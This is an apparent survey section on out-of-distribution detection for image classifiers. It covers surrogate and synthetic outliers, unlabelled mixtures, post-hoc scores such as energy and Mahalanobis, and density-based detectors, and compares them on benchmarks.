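### Surrogates from other datasets

The choice of surrogates can matter much more than the choice of objective. In another experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues used photographs of house numbers as surrogate outliers for CIFAR-10. A network with a rejection class, scored by p(in | x), rejected almost all house numbers in the test. But it accepted 54% of other outliers on average, including every image of uniform noise. This is the same failure as accepting x = −6 in the one-dimensional example. Outlier Exposure accepted 64% on average, and a classifier that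 had never seen an outlier accepted roughly 65%.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that good surrogate outliers need to be realistic and varied. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with surrogates from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured AUPR, roughly the share of alarms that are real outliers, averaged over thresholds. AUPR rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to 85.1% with 30, but only to 85.3% with 50. The number of images mattered less, as performance fell negligibly when they used just 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million.

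The surrogate outliers don't have to resemble the ones the detector meets in use. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as surrogates, it became better at detecting emojis. But the surrogates must not differ from the normal data in some trivial way. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that shrinking the two sets of images with different software settings can ruin a detector, because the network learns to spot the traces of resizing. It then separates the training data perfectly but fails on new outliers.

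Photographs of everyday objects are also poor substitutes for real outliers in some fields. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that they are not very informative for MVTec-AD, a collection of images for finding manufacturing defects. A scratched part looks almost exactly like an intact one, and a network can learn to tell machine parts from everyday objects without learning to detect scratches. The same paper finds that Outlier Exposure has trouble when the normal data are highly diverse.

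### Synthetic outliers

If no suitable dataset exists, a developer can generate outliers from the normal data. One early method trains a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this method with using real photographs as outliers, keeping the same network and using CIFAR-10 as the normal data. AUROC was 88.1% without outliers, 89.6% with generated ones, and 97.2% after further training on the real photographs.

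Later methods create outliers as points among the classifier's features rather than as whole images. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) estimates the distribution of each class's features and draws outliers from its low-likelihood regions. This assumes that the estimated distribution fits. If a class forms two clusters but is modelled as one, some synthetic outliers may land on normal inputs. NPOS (non-parametric outlier synthesis) is designed to avoid any assumption about the form of the distribution.

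Both methods still assume that real outliers will produce features in the same regions as the synthetic ones. This assumption can fail, since a network trained to tell cats from dogs may give a truck the features of a cat. A detector trained only on synthetic outliers counts as unsupervised here because its "outlier" labels, like a uniform background, are based on an assumption about where outliers lie and not on observations of real ones.

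### Unlabelled mixtures collected in use

A deployed classifier constantly receives new inputs. Most are normal and some are outliers, but nobody has labelled them. If outliers make up a share π of this stream, its density is

p_wild(x) = (1 − π) · p_in(x) + π · p_out(x)

Here p_out is the distribution of the real outliers, which no collection of surrogates is guaranteed to match. We call a detector that learns from such a mixture unsupervised, even though it learns from real outliers.

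Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, showed why the missing labels needn't be fatal. Suppose that we train a two-class network to separate known normal inputs from the mixture, as if everything in the mixture were an outlier. The ratio that it estimates is

p_wild(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x)/p_in(x)

This rises whenever p_out(x)/p_in(x) rises, so the ideal ranking is the same as if we had a pure set of outliers. The developer doesn't need to know π, as long as it is above zero.

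With limited data, however, the normal inputs in the mixture make learning harder. In the Gaussian example with outliers around 4, the ratio p_out/p_in is about 3,000 times higher at x = 2 than at x = 0. If those outliers make up only 10% of a mixture, the mixture's density divided by p_in rises only from 0.9 to 1.0 between the same points, a difference that can easily be missed in a small sample. Scott and Blanchard's bound on the resulting errors grows in proportion to 1/π, where π is the share of outliers in the mixture. At a share of 10%, one extra percentage point of error in separating the mixture from the normal data can mean up to ten extra points of missed outliers. At 1%, it can mean up to 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

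If the mixture contains no outliers, the network is trained to separate two identical distributions, and its verdicts may be arbitrary. Scott and Blanchard address this by adding a few uniformly distributed points to the mixture. If the mixture contains real outliers, the added points have little effect. Otherwise, they lead the detector to reject regions of low density, as in the result of Steinwart and colleagues.

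#### WOODS and SAL

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) adapted this idea to deep networks. Its method, WOODS, trains the detector to accept as few inputs from the mixture as possible, under two constraints. The detector may reject at most a fixed share of the labelled normal inputs, and the classifier must stay about as accurate as before.

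Suppose the mixture has 900 normal inputs and 100 outliers, and the detector may reject 5% of normal inputs, so it has to accept about 855 of them. It can get the total number of accepted inputs down to 855 only by rejecting all 100 outliers. In practice, WOODS replaces these counts with smooth losses and adds penalties for breaking the constraints. It increases these penalties during training for as long as a constraint remains violated.

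*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes SAL ("Separate And Learn"), a method that first tries to pick the outliers out of a mixture of unlabelled normal and outlying inputs. SAL starts with a classifier trained on labelled normal data. For each unlabelled input, it treats the predicted class as correct and computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how that input would change the network's weights. It subtracts the average gradient of the normal training data and finds the single direction in which the remaining gradients vary most. It selects inputs far out along this direction as candidate outliers, then trains a two-class detector on them and the normal data.

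Du and colleagues proved bounds on this filter's errors. The bounds hold only with plenty of data and outliers whose gradients differ sufficiently from those of normal inputs, among other conditions. Even a good filter lets some normal inputs through. Du and colleagues suggest a cut-off that about 95% of normal inputs fall below, so in the mixture of 900 normal inputs and 100 outliers, about 45 normal inputs would get through. These would make up nearly a third of the candidates even if the filter caught every outlier.

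On CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 1.9% for SAL and 7.8% for WOODS. These figures depend heavily on how researchers build the mixture. According to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), 10% of the mixture in these experiments comes from one outlier dataset, such as house numbers, and the test outliers come from that same dataset. Outlier Exposure has to detect unfamiliar kinds of outlier, so its results aren't directly comparable. The low error rates show that a detector can learn from recurring kinds of outlier, but they are weak evidence of how well it would detect a new kind when it first appears.

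The mixtures in such experiments are also artificial. Even *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests WOODS on images of plant diseases, builds its mixture from held-out plant images and a standard set of outlier photographs.

#### What contamination does to a detector

Scott and Blanchard assume that the normal inputs in the mixture follow the same distribution as the labelled ones, but often they don't. A web collection may contain pictures of dogs in a different style from those in the training set. A network trained to treat the whole collection as outliers can then learn to recognise the style, and may reject pictures of dogs that it should accept.

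Peng and colleagues report results for a benchmark that creates this situation by using CIFAR-10 as the normal data and Tiny ImageNet, which includes some of the same kinds of object, as the unlabelled collection. Outlier Exposure, which treats the whole collection as outliers, had an average FPR95 of 51%. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 46%, so contamination had removed the benefit of training on outliers.

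Earlier methods for this benchmark cluster similar images and use the labelled images in each cluster to decide whether the unlabelled ones are normal. Early in training, when the network's features are still poor, this produces many wrong labels, which the network then learns from. Peng and colleagues instead train the classifier on labelled images for 30 passes, then sort the unlabelled images into three groups by comparing their energies with those of the labelled ones. With CIFAR-10, an unlabelled image counts as normal if it looks more normal than 90% of the labelled images, and it receives its predicted class as a label. It counts as an outlier if it looks less normal than 70% of them. The method leaves the rest out of training.

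The classifier keeps learning from both selected groups, with an Outlier Exposure loss on the presumed outliers, and the method repeats the selection after every pass. Another loss pulls the features of images in the same class together and treats all presumed outliers as one extra class. Finally, Peng and colleagues train the network again on the final selection. This brought the average FPR95 down to 13.1%, compared with 20.5% without the discarded group and 19.0% without the second round of training.

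The method depends on good cut-offs. When Peng and colleagues lowered the cut-off for normal images from 90% to 60% and counted as outliers only images that looked less normal than 98% of the labelled ones, FPR95 rose to 87%, far worse than with no unlabelled data. The 13.1% was the lowest FPR95 among the cut-off combinations they list for this benchmark. A developer without labelled outliers couldn't compare combinations this way and might not find cut-offs that work as well.

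## How can a classifier trained only on known classes flag unknown inputs?

A developer who has no outliers to train on, not even unlabelled ones, can still use the classifier itself to detect them. The classifier computes features, then logits, then probabilities for each input, and an outlier may produce unusual values at any of these steps. Most detectors that use this are post-hoc methods, which compute a score S(x) from the trained classifier's internal values.

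Four simple scores underlie most later ones. The highest softmax probability and the energy score use the logits, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances use the features.

### Scores from the logits

The softmax score of Hendrycks and Gimpel, S(x) = −maxₖ pₖ(x), relies on the classifier being less confident about outliers than about normal inputs. Their CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, and the score separated these from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 95%. The score did much worse on outliers close to the training data. A program trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* averaged 93% confidence on words from weblogs, and the AUROC was only 61%.

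One weakness of this score is that it ignores the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information, the energy:

S(x) = E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

The biggest logits mostly determine the sum, so the energy is low when at least one class has a large logit. The table compares the two scores on three invented inputs to a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks.

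| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Highest probability | Log-sum-exp | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 4, 2) | 99.96% | 12.0004 | −12.0004 |
| (9, 1, −1) | 99.96% | 9.0004 | −9.0004 |
| (12, 12, 2) | 50.00% | 12.69 | −12.69 |

The first two inputs have identical softmax outputs because every logit in the second row is 3 lower than in the first. Their log-sum-exp values also differ by 3, so (9, 1, −1) is more unusual by energy. The third input, which might be a photograph of a cat and a dog together, is the most unusual of the three by softmax but the most normal by energy.

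A short identity relates the two scores:

log maxₖ pₖ(x) = maxₖ fₖ(x) + E(x)

Liu and colleagues point out that normal inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so these two terms partly cancel in the softmax score, which loses information. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had highest softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but log-sum-exp values of 11.19 and 7.11.

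Training gives some reason to expect low energies for normal inputs. Suppose that a training step moves the logits in the direction that most reduces the loss. It raises the logit of the correct class y in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers each other logit in proportion to its probability. For a small step, log-sum-exp then changes in proportion to

p_y − Σₖ pₖ²

A small gradient step on the logits under cross-entropy loss changes an input's energy in proportion to the correct class's probability minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all classes, and the energy falls when this difference is positive. It is positive whenever the correct class already has the highest probability. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.6 and the other two have 0.3 and 0.1, the difference is 0.14. Training therefore tends to lower the energy of the inputs it uses.

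Liu and colleagues' further claim that energy is theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs is too strong for an ordinary classifier, because adding a constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy without changing the training loss. The loss therefore doesn't determine how energy should vary across inputs or keep it high for outliers.

In CIFAR-10 experiments, energy reduced the average FPR95 over six outlier sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the AUROC on images of textures fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Another score that uses logits directly is the largest logit. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), others adopted this score because of the finding that ODIN owes its success to temperature scaling, which brings the softmax score back towards the logits.

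### Scores from the features

Logits summarise the features in one number per class, which may hide differences between normal inputs and outliers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measured distances among the features. Let h(x) be the feature vector of input x and μ_c the average feature vector of training inputs in class c. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary:

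S(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies within classes and how features vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input that deviates by 3 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 9, while one that deviates by 10 in only the second has a squared distance of 1. Ordinary distance would place the second input farther away.

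The formula follows from assuming that the features of each class have a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

h(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹h(x) − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h(x) + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when a classifier compares classes. The remaining terms form a linear function of the features, which the last layer of a neural network also computes. Gaussian classes thus lead to a softmax classifier. The Mahalanobis score restores the canceled term, which describes how extreme the features are.

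The reverse doesn't follow, since a softmax classifier can work well on features that aren't Gaussian. As evidence for their assumption, Lee and colleagues reported that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest average was about as accurate as using the original classifier.

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as outliers, FPR95 was 67.5% for the softmax score and 45.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 3.6% by adding an ODIN-like perturbation and combining distances from several layers. They weighted the layers using a logistic regression trained on validation samples of both normal inputs and outliers, so this version counts as supervised, although they report that tuning on normal data alone also works.

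The nearest-neighbour score drops the Gaussian assumption. It first scales each feature vector to length 1, z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and then measures the distance to the k-th closest training vector, z₍ₖ₎:

S(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

A small distance means that at least k training inputs lie close by, so the new input is in a dense region. Setting k above 1 keeps a single odd training example from making an outlier look normal.

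To see the difference from the Mahalanobis score, suppose the only class has a single feature and forms two tight clusters, at −5 and 5. (We leave out the scaling to length 1.) The class average is 0, so an outlier at 0 gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis score, even though its nearest-neighbour distance is about 5.

The search for neighbours doesn't use class labels, but the features come from a classifier trained with them. The detector must compare every new input with the entire training set, a drawback that Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) point out in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In their tests, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 27.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.0% for softmax. On CIFAR-100 the two were almost level, at 56.2% and 57.4%.

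### Activation shaping

Some outliers produce a few abnormally large activations, which inflate the logits and make the energy look normal. Activation shaping alters the activations before the logits and energy are computed. ReAct, an early version, clips every activation at a fixed maximum, such as a percentile of the values seen on normal data. Suppose a logit is the sum of ten activations. A normal input has ten activations of 1, while an outlier has nine of 0.2 and one of 8, so their logits are 10 and 9.8. Clipping at 1.5 leaves the normal logit at 10 but reduces the outlier's to 3.3. A later method, ASH, sets most activations to zero and scales up the rest, and SCALE showed that the scaling works without setting any to zero. AdaSCALE uses a separate scaling factor for each input, which requires several extra passes through the network. On ImageNet, with the widely used ResNet-50 network,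 *Catalyst* reports an average FPR95 of 57.5% for plain energy, 30.8% for ReAct, 22.8% for ASH and 21.9% for SCALE.

### Two methods from 2026

Catalyst builds on these methods by using information from just before the features are computed. The last stage of a convolutional network produces many channels, each a small grid of activations that shows how strongly a learned pattern appears in different parts of the image. The network averages each grid to get one feature, so a weak response everywhere can produce the same feature value as a strong response in one spot.

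Catalyst takes the maximum, standard deviation or mean of each grid, clips large values and adds up the results over all channels. This gives a factor γ(x), which multiplies the log-sum-exp:

S(x) = −γ(x) · log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

Combined with ReAct, the method in *Catalyst* lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet with ResNet-50 to 17.0%. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network, it reached 13.2%, compared with 21.1% for SCALE. The idea of recovering lost information explains the CIFAR-10 result better than the ImageNet one, because grid maxima did better than means on CIFAR-10 (13.2% against 19.9%), while the best ImageNet result came from the means, which are the features other methods already use. *Catalyst* covers only convolutional networks and finds marginal gains over SCALE on near-OOD images.

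The Vendi Novelty Score, the method of Pasarkar and Dieng, asks how much more diverse a class would become if the new input joined it. It measures the diversity of class c by comparing the scaled feature vectors of its N_c training inputs:

D_c = 1 / (average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)² over all pairs i, j)

If all the vectors point the same way, every product is 1 and so is the diversity. If they divide equally among m perpendicular directions, the diversity is m. The novelty of an input is the increase in log D_c when it joins the class. Computing this exactly is slow, so the method keeps only the main direction of each class, u_c. Multiplied by the class size, the novelty is then approximately

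2 − 2(u_c · z(x))² / λ_c

where λ_c is the average of (u_c · zᵢ)² over the class's training inputs. An input that lines up with u_c as well as a typical member scores about 0, and one perpendicular to it scores 2. The method adds up these scores over the most probable classes, giving more weight to those with higher softmax probabilities, so it uses both features and logits. It can also subtract a similar score for the training set as a whole.

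The table gives average FPR95 on ImageNet from Pasarkar and Dieng's tests. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Relative Mahalanobis is derived from Lee and colleagues' score. It scales the features to length 1 and subtracts the distance to the average of all training data.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 57.2% | 63.8% | 57.9% | 59.6% |
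| SCALE | 33.8% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 69.6% |
| AdaSCALE | 28.5% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 46.6% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 50.4% | 41.4% | 43.5% | 45.1% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 36.5% | 41.3% | 39.2% | 39.0% |

The Vendi Novelty Score has the best average, but both versions of activation scaling beat it on ResNet-50. On the transformers, SCALE does far worse than the plain softmax score. It relies on normal inputs having higher average activations than outliers, and Pasarkar and Dieng explain that this doesn't necessarily hold for transformers.

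A variant of a 2018 idea has the second-best average, so the older scores are still competitive. The new method has a clearer advantage in speed. With ResNet-50, it took 0.78 milliseconds per image, compared with 64.7 for relative Mahalanobis. It also worked as well with 1% of the training data as with all of it.

These results can't be compared directly with Catalyst's because the outlier sets differ. SCALE's FPR95 on ResNet-50 is 21.9% in one paper and 33.8% in the other, which includes near-OOD images. Both new methods have settings that were tuned on artificial outliers, using random noise for the Vendi Novelty Score and normal images with added noise for Catalyst. The methods therefore still count as unsupervised, but settings that work well on noise may not suit real outliers.

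### How the classifier's training changes which score works

Even with the same architecture, which score works best depends on how developers trained the classifier. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. These methods included training on blended or otherwise altered images, training on images designed to cause mistakes, and newer procedures that aim for the highest accuracy. They tested each classifier with 21 post-hoc detectors on eight outlier sets, ranging from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

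Earlier studies had suggested that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting outliers. Krumpl and colleagues found that this held only up to 76.2% accuracy, the level of the standard ResNet-50. Below that level, accuracy and AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.38. Above it, the correlation was only −0.08, which suggests that extra accuracy doesn't help on average. For some detectors, including ReAct and SCALE, AUROC fell markedly above that level.

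They also calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of outlier explained the most, at 34%. The interaction between classifier and detector came next at 21%, far more than either factor explained alone. This means that a detector can do well on one classifier and badly on another. When they left out near-OOD images, on which all the detectors struggled, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

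Training on blended images, for example, compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits. This hurts ReAct and SCALE, which depend on the size of activations. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 classifiers, but its results varied widely. GRAM, a 2020 method that uses activation statistics from many layers, was more consistent. Its AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower than with the standard classifier.

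Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours or GRAM, for classifiers with heavily modified training. They used a validation set containing outliers to tune the detectors that have adjustable settings, so a developer without outliers may get worse results from those detectors.

The same study shows that the softmax score partly detects the classifier's mistakes instead of outliers. Its AUROC was 90.7% when the classifier had labelled the normal images correctly, but only 67.7% when it had misclassified them. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC dropped much less, from 89.1% to 84.0%.

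### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better score can't solve such problems. Logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class fits, and feature-based scores measure whether the input produces unusual features. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier has to learn only what separates its own classes, so it may ignore whatever makes an outlier different.

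One clear example is a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It was 95% accurate on those classes, but its features for pictures of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Its training never required it to tell cats from dogs, so it hadn't learned to. In another small experiment, a classifier for cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

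Uncertainty can also be high for normal inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and could correctly have more than one label. Li and colleagues tested whether scores based on logits could distinguish such photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside the 1,000 known classes, and found an AUROC of only about 60%. This is much worse than in the invented example with logits of (12, 12, 2), where energy handled an ambiguous image well. The difference is presumably because classifiers often don't give every object in a picture such a large logit.

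ImageNet classifiers make the opposite error with images of striped patterns, which they often assign to a known class with high confidence. All the logit-based scores that Li and colleagues tried performed near chance on these images.

These examples can't show how common such failures are, so Li and colleagues also tested standard ImageNet classifiers. Using the classifiers' features, they trained a linear "oracle" to separate normal images from a particular set of outliers. Even with this training, the oracle couldn't separate some outliers from normal images. On ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was below 95% even for the largest network they tested.

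This shortfall is a limit only for linear classifiers, though Li and colleagues call it irreducible for any method that uses these features. The Mahalanobis score is a quadratic function of the features, so it could in principle separate a normal cluster from outliers surrounding it, which no linear classifier can do. Detectors such as GRAM also use earlier layers, which may contain information missing from the final features.

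A second experiment supports the objection better. Li and colleagues used outliers to select the combinations of features that best distinguished them from normal data, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The classifier had therefore learned useful features, but the score mixed them with irrelevant ones. For one network, the best selection for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and nature photographs. A developer with only normal data can't know which features to select.

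Li and colleagues make a similar argument against methods that measure uncertainty about a classifier's weights, for example by comparing several trained networks. With unlimited normal data, this uncertainty would disappear, but outliers would still exist. In a test with three classes, such a method got worse at detecting outliers as the normal training data grew.

#### When the scores work anyway

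The usual reply is that a score can measure the wrong thing and still rank inputs well, as the softmax score did for the overconfident digit classifier. Li and colleagues' own results partly support this. Across 14 networks and three outlier sets, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, which is poor but better than the roughly 95% expected from a score with no information about outliers.

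The objection also applies to every other detector trained without outliers. The ideal ranking depends on the density ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x), and normal data alone contain no information about p_out. These detectors therefore have to rank inputs by a substitute for the ratio, and how well they work in practice depends on how closely that substitute matches the ratio for the outliers they encounter.

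The match is good when outliers differ from normal inputs in ways the classifier had to learn. With ResNet-50, the Vendi Novelty Score had an FPR95 of 6.9% on nature photographs and 74.6% on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD set. Both tests used the same classifier and score, so the difference came from the outliers. Classifiers that have learned many varied classes tend to have more of the features needed, and Li and colleagues agree that such extensive training generally helps. The reply is weakest for narrow classifiers and outliers that closely resemble a known class, as with the dogs and cats.

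Some apparent failures are faults in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one near-OOD benchmark included one of the classifier's own training classes among the outliers. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6%, well below chance, to 91.1%. But the paper also found a gap between unsupervised detectors and an oracle with access to outliers, which agrees with Li and colleagues.

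The detector's purpose also matters, because rejecting ambiguous normal inputs may be useful if the goal is to prevent wrong answers. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, the softmax score separated correctly classified normal images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 84.8%, while GRAM did no better than chance. However, the softmax score misses a dog that the classifier confidently calls a cat, and GRAM is the more faithful outlier detector of the two.

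A developer can get some idea of whether a classifier can flag unknown inputs in a particular task by training it without some of the known classes and using those as test outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this with text. When they left out 5 of 20 newsgroup subjects, the softmax score detected them with an AUROC of 75%. When they left out 12 of 52 subjects from Reuters news stories, the AUROC was 95%.

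## Can a detector work with no labels at all?

A detector without labels has to learn what is normal from the data alone, for example from a million photographs of finished factory parts, nearly all of them intact. It can estimate how densely normal data fill each region of the input space and reject inputs from sparse regions. It can learn to compress and rebuild normal inputs, then reject those it rebuilds badly. It can also learn features through a task that needs no labels and measure distances between the features of different inputs. One-class support vector machines instead draw a boundary around the data directly.

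### Density estimation

A density-based detector fits a model p(x) to the normal data and uses S(x) = −log p(x) as its score. For images, p(x) usually comes from a deep generative model, which learns to produce new examples like its training data. PixelCNN, for instance, predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities. Glow, a normalizing flow, reversibly transforms an image x into a list of numbers f(x) that should follow a standard Gaussian distribution p_z. This gives

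log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

These models can fail badly as detectors, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow on one set of images and measured the density it assigned to another. The table gives their results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

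| Training data | Normal test images | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

In both rows, the outliers look more normal than the normal images. Over 3,072 pixel values, a gap of 1.07 bits per value makes the density of a typical house number roughly 10⁹⁹⁰ times higher. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, which computes an approximate density, failed in the same way. The reverse case works, since a Glow model trained on house numbers doesn't give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

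Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term, because it was the part of the formula that favoured house numbers. But a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image also failed.

### Typical sets

The CIFAR-10 model never generates anything like a house number, even though it assigns house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) explain this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region with very high density can still contain almost no probability if its volume is tiny.

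A standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions is an example. Its density is highest at the origin, where it is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at a distance of √3072 ≈ 55.4. But there is far more volume around that distance than near the origin, so almost every sample lies between 52 and 59 from the origin. If the origin represents a plain grey image, samples look like static rather than plain grey. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. Points in it have a log-density close to the average, so an input with an unusually high density is atypical too.

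Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for a batch of M inputs. It rejects the batch if

|(1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H| > ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. They set ε by drawing many batches from held-out normal data, so that the test rejects about 1% of normal batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test caught 42% of batches of two house numbers and every batch of ten. An ordinary t-test on the log-densities did just as well, catching 44% and 100%, so the gain came from rejecting unusually high densities and not from the details of the test.

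Batches help only if all their inputs come from the same source, and we usually can't assume that when a detector is in use. The test also fails when outliers have typical densities. For a Glow model trained on photographs of faces, the densities of faces and CIFAR images overlapped almost completely, so no rule based on density alone could have separated them.

### Why simple images have high densities

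The average log-density of outliers from a distribution Q under a model p splits into two parts:

average of log p(x) over Q = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖p)

The entropy H(Q) measures how varied the outliers are, and the divergence KL(Q‖p) measures how badly the model fits them. Outliers can therefore have a high density despite a poor fit, as long as they vary little. Suppose each coordinate follows a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 for normal inputs and 0.5 for outliers. Even if p matches the distribution of normal inputs exactly, the average of −log p(x) per coordinate is 1.42 for normal inputs and 1.04 for outliers. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on this decomposition to show that increasing the entropy of the outliers can improve detection, and confirms this on ten pairs of datasets.

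For images, low entropy roughly means simplicity. In a picture with large smooth areas, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, whatever the picture shows. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models* (2019) corrects for this with an ordinary image compressor. If the compressed file has L(x) bits, the score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A simple image has a small value of −log₂ p(x), but it also compresses well, so the two effects largely cancel.

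### Likelihood ratios

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar correction with a second generative model. It assumes that an input has a background part, such as the black area around a digit, and a semantic part, such as the digit itself. In the paper's Fashion-MNIST experiment, the share of black pixels in an image correlated at 0.85 with the image's log-density.

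The second model has the same architecture, but it trains on normal inputs in which random pixels have been replaced (usually 10–20% of them). This destroys the meaningful patterns and leaves general background statistics. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the difference

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and a low value marks an outlier. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as outliers, AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93.1%. With Fashion-MNIST and digits, it rose from 8.9% to 99.4%.

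The method also helps with DNA sequences. Ren and colleagues trained a model on ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. The model's density for a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria. Using the ratio instead reduced this dependence and raised AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%.

Ren and colleagues tuned the CIFAR-10 detector on artificial outliers, made by turning normal images greyscale, so it counts as unsupervised by the convention used here. They tuned the clothing detector on pictures of letters and the bacteria detector on classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, so those two count as supervised.

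### When the density is exactly right

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that better models and more data won't necessarily solve the problem, because density depends on how we choose to describe the data.

If a machine makes cubes with side lengths x spread evenly between 1 and 2 centimetres, the probability density of x is 1 for every cube. If we describe the same cubes by their volume x³, the density becomes 1/(3x²), which falls from 0.33 for the smallest cubes to 0.08 for the largest. A detector that rejects low densities then rejects large cubes. If we describe them by 1/x, the density is x², and the detector rejects small cubes. All three densities are correct, and the three descriptions contain the same information.

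The general rule for a reversible change of description f is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some invertible transformation f of the data can turn the densities into almost any positive scores. One choice of f makes the density the same everywhere, which also defeats typicality tests. Even if the overall distribution must stay fixed, for example as a standard Gaussian, a continuous transformation can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier in two or more dimensions.

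The argument relies on the explicit principle that, with unlimited data, re-expressing the inputs shouldn't change which of them are anomalies. Someone with a good reason to prefer one description of the inputs can reject this principle, but the detector's success then depends on that reason as well as on the density. Pixel values are a poor candidate for the preferred description because they reflect arbitrary choices about cameras and image processing.

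A ratio of two densities avoids this problem, because both change by the same factor and the factor cancels. But it requires an explicit guess about how outliers are distributed. Ren and colleagues use a background model for that guess, and the complexity correction uses a compressor. Plain density scores also rely on a guess, since Steinwart and colleagues found that they implicitly treat outliers as uniform. Those outliers are uniform only in the description of the data that the developer uses.

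### Is the model to blame after all?

Researchers still disagree about why real generative models fail. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) and *Resultant* (2024) both describe work that disputes the typical-set explanation and blames errors in the estimated density instead. If photographs of animals and of house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of the animals would give house numbers a density of zero, so any high density must be an error. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes both densities positive everywhere.

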